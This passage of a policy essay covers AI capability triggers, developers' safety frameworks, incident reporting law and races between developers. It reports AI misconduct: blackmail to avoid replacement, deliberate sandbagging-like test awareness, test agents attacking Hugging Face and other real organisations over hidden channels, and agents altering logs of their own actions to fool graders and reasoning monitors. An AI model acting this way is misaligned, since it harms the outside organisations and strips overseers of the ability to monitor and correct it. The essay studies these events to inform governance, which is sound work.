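These numbers are only useful if the test can measure capability at the trigger level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete software tasks that take an expert three months, or about 480 working hours. With d at four months, the trigger would be at 60 hours for a one-year response and 7.5 hours for a two-year response. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it could not have applied the 60-hour trigger properly. Opus 4.6 had already passed the 7.5-hour trigger by METR's best estimate of 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it might not have. If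 the true figure was 66 hours, the estimate was almost ten months behind.

The interval is wide partly because few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. In January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe abilities related to AI research as getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Modelling choices matter too, though less so far. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent, equivalent to a little over one month of warning.

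The time horizon also leaves out much of what a regulator would want to know. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures how difficult the tasks are for humans, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. They do not test knowledge about pathogens or whether a model would try to escape human control. METR (2026) also notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months require people to work together.

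Real work seems to be harder for models than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a sceptic about fast timelines, compares benchmark-based forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecast task lengths at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as the tasks models complete inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If danger depends on messy real work, a trigger based on benchmarks might fire 20 months earlier than necessary. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, which would mean a longer doubling time for real work. But a regulator cannot simply adopt the slower figure, because a hacker's tasks may resemble the benchmark more than an office worker's do.

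Abilities that depend on judgment may have no doubling time. METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the results useful, but within a year their ratings of the best models rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Such a rating can serve as a trigger, but the formula cannot convert it into a number of months.

### The price of an early alarm

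A low trigger fires while the danger is still distant, and the danger may never arrive. Suppose that each further doubling has an 80 percent chance of happening before progress stalls. If d is four months, a response that takes a year must start three doublings early, when the chance that models ever reach the dangerous level is 0.8³, or 51 percent. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of safeguards, that the response costs 30 and that a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000.

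| Response time | Trigger | Chance of reaching the dangerous level | Expected loss prevented | Cost of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% of D | 72% | 36 | 30 |
| 12 months | 12.5% of D | 51% | 26 | 30 |
| 24 months | 1.6% of D | 26% | 13 | 30 |

On average, only the government with the six-month response gains more than it loses by acting, because the two slower governments would have to act too early. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, all three should act, although the slowest would raise a false alarm about three times in four.

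False alarms also damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, as Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the table leaves out this harm. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025) raise a similar worry about flood planning in *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*. They warn that accepting a striking new result too early can lead to poor investments and "whiplash" when scientists revise it, and they would have planners act on a claim only after a diverse group of experts has judged the evidence strong enough. This would reduce false alarms, but convening the experts lengthens the response time, so the trigger would have to be lower still.

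A better way to reduce the cost is to prepare on weak early signals and act on strong later ones, as Haasnoot and colleagues recommend. When the Dutch flood programme saw signs that sea level might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it commissioned more research and kept its construction schedule. An AI regulator could likewise respond to a low trigger by drafting an order and checking that developers can switch a model off. If that preparation took 18 months of a two-year response, the expensive restriction would need only six months' warning, and its trigger could be set at 35 percent of D instead of 1.6 percent.

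### Laws that activate themselves

Passing legislation can take up much of the response time, but legislators can do it in advance. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that they pass contingent statutes now, whose provisions take effect only if specified conditions occur. Some would work as triggers. Once AI systems pass a certain point, for example, a law might ban them from synthesising the biological agents they design. Others would work as sliding scales, narrowing access to models for medical research as the models become more powerful. Branching laws could respond to opposite outcomes, for example by raising unemployment benefits if AI destroys jobs and improving sick leave if it creates them. Skladany adds that companies would know in advance which rules their progress would bring into force.

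The EU's AI Act already contains a simple trigger of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk, and additional duties follow. Officials need not agree on the model's abilities first. Computing power is easy to count, and a developer knows the figure before training starts, so the trigger gives early warning. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, since developers can improve a model in other ways.

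A statute tied to a test score would be closer to what matters but would become outdated sooner. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that developers' training data sometimes includes the test questions. A known threshold also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly or release a model just below it. Bennear and Wiener suggest a hybrid that leaves the test to regular review, which would reduce these problems but could let the reviewing agency weaken the rule.

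A contingent statute also has to name an action that will still make sense years later. Skladany points out that legislators can amend the law at any time. That is a reason to pass one despite uncertainty, but it also gives the affected developers a chance to lobby for repeal as the threshold approaches. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests a use with fewer opponents, in which public bodies set such triggers for their own AI systems. Certain incidents or new abilities would then automatically tighten access controls or suspend a system.

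### Developers' own thresholds

Several developers have published safety frameworks that work as private triggers. Each defines dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice serious help in building a biological weapon, and the safeguards required when a model reaches them. Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels, OpenAI its High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind its Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits these policies with firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards and with naming the people who decide.

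The companies have since both strengthened and weakened their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. That September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist human control. The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if safeguards were not ready. It substituted weaker commitments, including regular public risk reports, and argued that a pause by one company would leave less careful developers in the lead.

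Skladany considers such pledges insufficient because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties and leave private companies to decide how much safety is enough. California's SB 53 partly addresses the lack of penalties, since large developers can now face fines for failing to follow their own frameworks. But companies still decide how much safety is enough, and a company can avoid a fine by promising less, provided that it publishes and explains the change.

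### Exceptions when a competitor goes ahead

Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025 but promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Mengesha sees some merit in stating these conditions openly, but notes that the exception relaxes commitments without reducing the harm.

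Whether the reasoning is sound depends on the danger. If a competitor's model already gives novices instructions for making a weapon, a second model that does the same may add little risk. Loss of control is different because each unsafe system adds another chance of it. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 percent, nearly double the risk from one system.

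The exceptions also make every threshold depend on the least careful company. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of going ahead without safeguards. If the other four follow whenever one does, there is a 41 percent chance that no threshold holds. If the others keep their commitments whatever a competitor does, probably at most one goes ahead. A company might also abandon its safeguards because of a mistaken belief about a competitor. An exception would do less damage if it required an outside body to confirm that the competitor had crossed the threshold, and if it expired when the competitor fixed the problem.

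### Who decides that a threshold has been met

As with limited releases, the developer usually makes this decision itself. An outside evaluator is more independent but depends on the developer for access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions. Researchers at both organizations were also very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, so publishing it would not have settled the matter.

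A government inspector could examine the same material in confidence and order a response. That would give the decision legal force, but outsiders would still have to trust a judgment they could not check.

The burden of proof may matter as much as who judges. A trigger could fire only when evaluators are confident that a model has passed the threshold, or it could fire unless they are confident that the model has not. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, the two rules would fire about 3.6 doublings apart. At four months per doubling, that is more than 14 months, longer than the warning time of a trigger at one eighth of D.

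Anthropic applied the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its third safety level without having established that the model needed them. The safeguards were affordable and the model stayed on sale, so the case does not show whether a company would be as cautious under the same uncertainty if the rule required it to stop.

### A registry of planned responses

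A trigger in one company's framework does not tell anyone else what to do. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Current frameworks have no clear response to this, and cloud providers, governments and other developers might each wait for somebody else to act. Mengesha also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the threshold was.

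Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with changing members would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario relevant to them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and keep sensitive ones confidential. It might find, for instance, that a developer expects its cloud provider to shut down a stolen model within an hour, while the provider intends to wait for a court order.

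Good plans could earn a company lighter supervision or access to public computing resources. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger fired. The bond would have to exceed what the company could earn by carrying on, and somebody would still have to decide whether the trigger had fired. Mengesha also acknowledges that the scenarios might miss the crisis that happens, that companies could file plans they do not intend to carry out, and that officials might mistake a complete set of plans for readiness.

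A minimal version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. The exercises could be the most valuable part because they would show how long participants actually take to respond. Without that measurement, a regulator has to guess R, and an error of one year puts the trigger off by a factor of eight.

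## Whether warnings come, and whether governments act on them

Exercises can show how long officials take to respond, but in a real emergency officials also need a warning to respond to. Four things can go wrong. There may be no warning sign before the catastrophe. A sign may exist but stay hidden because the AI system conceals it, nobody looks for it, or a company keeps it quiet. Officials may see a sign but fail to agree on what it means, or they may understand it and still do nothing.

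The four failures compound. If the chance of avoiding each one is 80 percent, a dangerous system leads to action 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the time. Eliminating one failure raises that only to 51 percent, so better monitoring does little good if the government would not act on the results.

### Why more capable systems may give fewer warnings

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines these possibilities for AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and would gain by escaping their developers' control. A weak system of this kind may try too early, fail and alert everyone. A more capable one can foresee that its developers would retrain it or switch it off after a failed attempt, so it behaves well until an attempt would succeed. Visible failures may therefore become rarer as systems improve, even if the underlying problem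 remains. Carlsmith expected some warnings but doubted that they would be enough, since noticing a problem is easier than solving it.

How much a clean test result lowers the estimated risk depends on how likely the tests are to detect a dangerous system. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and that the tests would detect a dangerous system with probability w. If they find nothing, the chance of danger falls to 2.4 percent when w is 90 percent, but only to 17 percent when w is 20 percent. A developer that runs the same tests on each new model could see its results improve while they became less informative.

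A system that hides its behaviour must be able to tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group and 50 percent for guessing.

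There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. When asked to consider first whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This correlation does not show that the conclusion changed the behaviour, because something else about a run could have influenced both.

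In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed too, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

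By 2026, models' suspicion that they were being tested was interfering with the tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, when Apollo tested an early version, the model voiced this suspicion so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Testers have much less to go on if a model suspects a test without writing that down.

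### Why weaker systems may fail first

To hide successfully, a system must recognise tests reliably, keep its plans out of any reasoning that people can read, and judge correctly when it has become strong enough to stop hiding. These abilities are unlikely to arrive together, and a system with only some of them would probably get caught. Paul Christiano argued more generally in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, somebody will have built a slightly less capable one. On this view, smaller failures should come before a catastrophic one.

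A warning is also more likely when many copies of a model are at work. If a million copies each had an independent one in 100,000 chance of acting too early, about ten would do so on average, and the chance that none did would be about 0.005 percent. But copies of one model are not independent and may all decide to wait, in which case a million give little more warning than one. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon may also act early despite poor odds of success, which would produce more warnings.

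Carlsmith's argument and the contrary one are compatible, since both allow for a period in which systems can misbehave seriously but cannot yet hide it. They differ over how long this period will last and whether people will fix the cause or only the visible behaviour. Regulators will have time to learn if the period covers several generations of models, but will have to do most of their learning within months if it covers only one.

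### Two drug disasters and the laws that followed

Medicine has the clearest record of what governments do after an indisputable warning. In autumn 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved by its maker in a poisonous solvent. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons shipped (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). In June 1938, about eight months after the first reports, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

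Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Doctors took four years to connect the defects to the drug, although the limb defects were so rare that most doctors had never seen a case. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned about the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany within days. The table gives the dates of the main laws that followed.

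| Jurisdiction | Law | Months after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kefauver–Harris Amendments, October 1962 | 11 |
| European Economic Community | First medicines directive, January 1965 | 38 |
| United Kingdom | Medicines Act, October 1968 | 83 |
| West Germany | Medicines Act, August 1976 | 177 |

Of the four countries, the United States had the fewest victims and acted first. Thalidomide had never gone on sale there because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company for better evidence of safety. But Congress already had a bill from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. The 1938 law had likewise spent five years in Congress before the sulfanilamide deaths. In both cases, the disaster led Congress to pass a bill it was already considering.

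A disadvantage of this is that the disaster led Congress to pass the bill at hand, which was not necessarily the one the evidence called for. The main new requirement of 1962 was proof that a drug works, which had little to do with birth defects. Kelsey had been able to hold the drug back because of the 1938 safety requirement.

In both disasters, learning also depended on survivors. Inspectors traced the elixir by questioning doctors, salesmen and patients' families. Lenz questioned mothers of affected and unaffected children and compared their answers. American legislators learned from birth defects in Europe. A catastrophe that reached everyone would leave no unaffected group for comparison and no other country to learn from it.

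### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, who was cautious about adaptive regulation for risks that could end civilisation, had explained why governments neglect such risks in an earlier article, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Fishermen can watch their catch shrink from year to year, but people have never experienced the rare, extreme events that Wiener calls "uncommons" problems.

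Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect. People judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, and here they have none. Compassion does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a threat to billions may move people less than a threat to one named child. Finally, a catastrophe that destroyed courts and governments would leave no means of punishing whoever caused it, so the prospect of punishment deters nobody. As the toll rises, each additional death therefore adds less to the pressure for prevention, and eventually none.

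Governments sometimes act without a disaster. In July 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left scars visible through small telescopes. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth. The impacts on Jupiter were a vivid example of the danger, and the search was cheap and threatened no industry. A warning about AI may be just as vivid, but acting on it costs more, and companies with a lot to lose can oppose any action.

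### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a run of AI incidents did little lasting damage, and many people took them as warnings. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

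| Incident | Began | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 12 May (first unapproved message) | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three intrusions by Anthropic models | April (the earliest) | 24 July | 30 July |
| Tests at the UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI agents and a German website | Spring | Not known | 4 September |

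Inside OpenAI, a warning did not reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know this. Their repair happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had rebuilt their channel and reached Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion. KQED reports that Hugging Face shut the attack down by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

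Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched 141,006 test runs and took two days to identify three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Anthropic had held records of the incidents for up to three months before anyone looked, and the two organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents. This kind of hidden warning is much easier to deal with than a deceptive AI system, because somebody only has to read the existing evidence.

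The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found its own incident sooner. An alarm on 28 July led staff to stop the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, including an attempt to trick a volunteer into accepting harmful code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, apparently in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one connected sequence, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent trials.

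OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The monitoring would probably do less well in the next incident, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one. It also relies on models writing down what they intend. Some of the agents had already worked on altering the records of their own actions. They did so to fool an automated grader, according to Forlini, but a system trying to fool its developers would need the same skill.

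### Disagreement about what the incidents meant

The incidents were public and nobody disputed the main facts, but observers disagreed about their implications. In an Associated Press story, Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" against making models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that the abilities that make models good at attack also make them good at defence, and that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money. OpenAI later used the words "warning shot" too.

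There is a technical disagreement behind this. One explanation is that the tests were badly set up. The companies had switched off safeguards, and some tasks may have been impossible. In Anthropic's tests, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach real systems. Anthropic therefore regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product.

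The other explanation is that the models were willing to do things nobody had asked for. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real. Some OpenAI agents refused to join the attack, so the others could have refused too. AISI could not establish when its agent knew its actions were real.

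The usual worry about models that recognise tests is that they may behave well because they suspect they are being tested. But a model may also do real harm because it mistakes the real world for a test. Convincing models that a test is real, or that the real world may be a test, could reduce one of these problems and worsen the other.

Regulators can act before settling whether the tests were badly set up or the models were too willing to attack. Developers should contain and monitor the tests better in either case, but more urgently if the models were too willing to attack. The explanation matters for more disruptive steps. Pausing the development of more capable models makes sense if the models' dispositions are at fault, but much less sense if a contractor left an internet connection open.

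### What the companies did not have to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On 10 August an official from that office told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had disclosed the attack voluntarily.

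Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident. Three categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack arguably met some of these conditions, but it is doubtful that it met them all. Legislators had chosen this narrow scope. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

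A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs cannot provide advance warning of that harm. Arnold and Llerena add that nobody can judge whether an incident involved deception, or shows a higher risk of catastrophe, without the information the report is supposed to provide. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or expose security failures. They would also cover models in internal use and give agencies the power to investigate, because current laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary.

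Broader duties could bring officials more reports than they can read, and they give companies a reason to search less thoroughly, because companies must report whatever they find. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise minor reports, and setting minimum standards for testing so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not looking. Air safety agencies and others have long experience with such problems, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries. But it excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. When the AI system is the intruder, as at Hugging Face, the incident is harder to classify as a matter of safety or security.

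The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws. Developers would have 72 hours to report, and three of the four reporting triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Members of the public, like developers, can already submit confidential reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

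Because disclosure was voluntary, each company decided what outsiders could learn. OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts, which METR praised as an excellent precedent. But Mission Local reports that the review covered only 26 June to 13 July, and Forlini reports that it covered mainly the last week of that period, so it left out late May, when the OpenAI team first noticed something. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed, drawing on outside research and two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI then acknowledged the episode, which it had kept quiet for weeks according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

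### Voluntary and binding responses

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump announced the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the president also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

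The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against.

European officials could act without a new agreement because the AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,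 whichever is higher. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts internal testing outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the EU cannot use its powers, the strongest of any regulator here, on the activity that caused the incidents.

| Response | Months after 21 July | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's new internal controls, August | 1 | None |
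| White House accord, 29 September | 2.3 | None |
| European Commission's questions, by mid-October | 3 | Under an existing law, if it applies |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, November | about 4 | Existing law, for a court to decide |
| Dates for safety teams and auditors, set on 3 December | 4.4 | None |
| Auditors in place, 31 December | 5.4 | None |
| Minimum standards, 31 January 2027 | 6.4 | None |

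All the quick changes were voluntary, and the binding powers came from laws that predate the incidents. No response in the table created a new duty that a court could enforce. Voluntary measures were still useful. OpenAI began to require monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all tests and training where they use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No government has yet imposed a trigger with a stated response time on a developer, but OpenAI is free to drop this one.

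Warnings help only if they come early enough for governments to respond in time. About eight months will have passed between the first signs, which OpenAI staff noticed in late May, and the minimum standards due at the end of January. If capabilities double every four months, the first models the standards apply to will be about four times as capable as the models that prompted them.

Both American drug laws grew out of bills that were already before Congress when disaster struck. California had passed a bill too, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Eight members of Congress had written to him that the risks it addressed were "hypothetical". The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener was running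 for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but mandatory audits would at least have given outsiders a legal basis for asking about the signs seen in May.

### A race in which warnings change nothing

Competition may explain why a warning that everyone understands has little effect. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy a very advanced AI system. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V, of which the follower keeps a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. The payoffs are

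Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower suffers the same catastrophe as the leader, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels when a player compares them. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because there each player deploys even though it expects a loss.

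Suppose that V is 100, I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 80 percent, and that the winner takes everything. Leading is worth −130 and following −200, so each side races to lead. If a warning convinces both sides that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the payoffs become −330 and −400. Leading is still better by 70, so neither side slows down. The suicide region, which ran from V = 12.5 to V = 262.5, now extends to V = 512.5.

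A warning can even speed up the race. If each side believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, each expects that leading will also reduce the danger, which raises the advantage of leading to 120. Doubling D then raises it to 170, so a company that is alarmed by an incident and distrusts its competitors would speed up.

Tan considers only warnings that change the estimated size of the catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 gave more evidence about its probability, and π does not cancel. If both sides lower their estimate of π from 80 to 50 percent, the advantage of leading shrinks from 70 to 40. In this example, though, the advantage disappears only if π falls below 10 percent, so the correction is small.

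A more important assumption is that somebody will deploy in any case, which leaves out the possibility that both companies wait and no catastrophe occurs. If, instead, a company that holds back expects its rival to deploy with probability q, and mutual waiting is worth 0, then waiting is worth −200q and deploying −130. The company should therefore deploy only if q is above 65 percent. If a warning doubles D, the threshold rises to 82.5 percent. In this version a warning does slow the race, if each side thinks there is a fair chance that the other will wait.

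A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, similarly finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the time before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the rival is certain to accelerate, so q is 100 percent. The dispute is therefore about what competitors believe about each other, which governments can influence by verifying what each competitor is doing. Tan agrees that verification would calm a race while the rival is far behind, but expects a sprint once the rival is close.

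The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful for the present market, in which several companies sell models of similar ability. In the example, the advantage of leading disappears if the loser keeps more than about 44 percent of the prize. Tan has in mind a future system that would give its owner decisive power over everyone else, and the loser's share might then be close to zero.

OpenAI's response to the attack does not fit Tan's model easily. The company paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But OpenAI faced consequences that its rivals did not, including investigations and damage to its reputation. Tan's model predicts that such private costs would slow a developer, and Tan recommends that governments impose them through liability. So the pause may show only that an incident restrains the company that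 causes it. The pause also did not take OpenAI out of competition for long. By 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked its newly released GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models.

### How much one case can show

The incidents are good evidence that AI systems can fail visibly before they fail catastrophically. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, but the two organisations counted different things, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The counts also omit any actions that a system successfully concealed, so they cannot show that hidden failures are rare.

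It is also too early to conclude that governments ignored the warning. Congress passed the American drug laws about eight and eleven months after the alarms that prompted them, and the same intervals after the Hugging Face attack would end in March and June 2027. Those laws followed deaths and birth defects, while this attack injured nobody, so a comparable law in the same time would be an unusually strong response. Unlike those drugs, however, AI may become several times more powerful while Congress deliberates.

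The case is a poor guide to how governments would treat a warning that was difficult to act on. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted what had happened, and the accord mostly consisted of controls and audits that the companies were willing to accept. An incident that its developer denied, or that warranted withdrawing a profitable model, would be a harder test. The closest example so far is the US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline, and it preceded all of these disclosures.

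## Acting before the evidence is conclusive

A government that expects warnings about AI to come late, or expects to hesitate when they come, can act beforehand. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 range from collecting better evidence to halting development, and they differ in how much warning they need to work.

### Rules that exist to produce evidence

Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 called for rules grounded in empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of proof makes the evidence harder to obtain, because developers can keep it to themselves. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

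Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. Tests readily catch a model that insults an ethnic group, but subtler stereotypes remain after developers train the insults away. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine flights without a loss do not rule out a failure rate of 28 percent per flight at the usual 5 percent significance level.

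Casper and colleagues are suspicious of some calls for more evidence, because the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such calls to delay regulation. They point out that a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Those ties do not make the article's argument wrong, however, and the article called for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, so the two sides are closer on that point than the dispute suggests.

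Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule now. If a law requires developers to register every model trained above some threshold of computing power, the worst result of setting that threshold badly is unnecessary paperwork.

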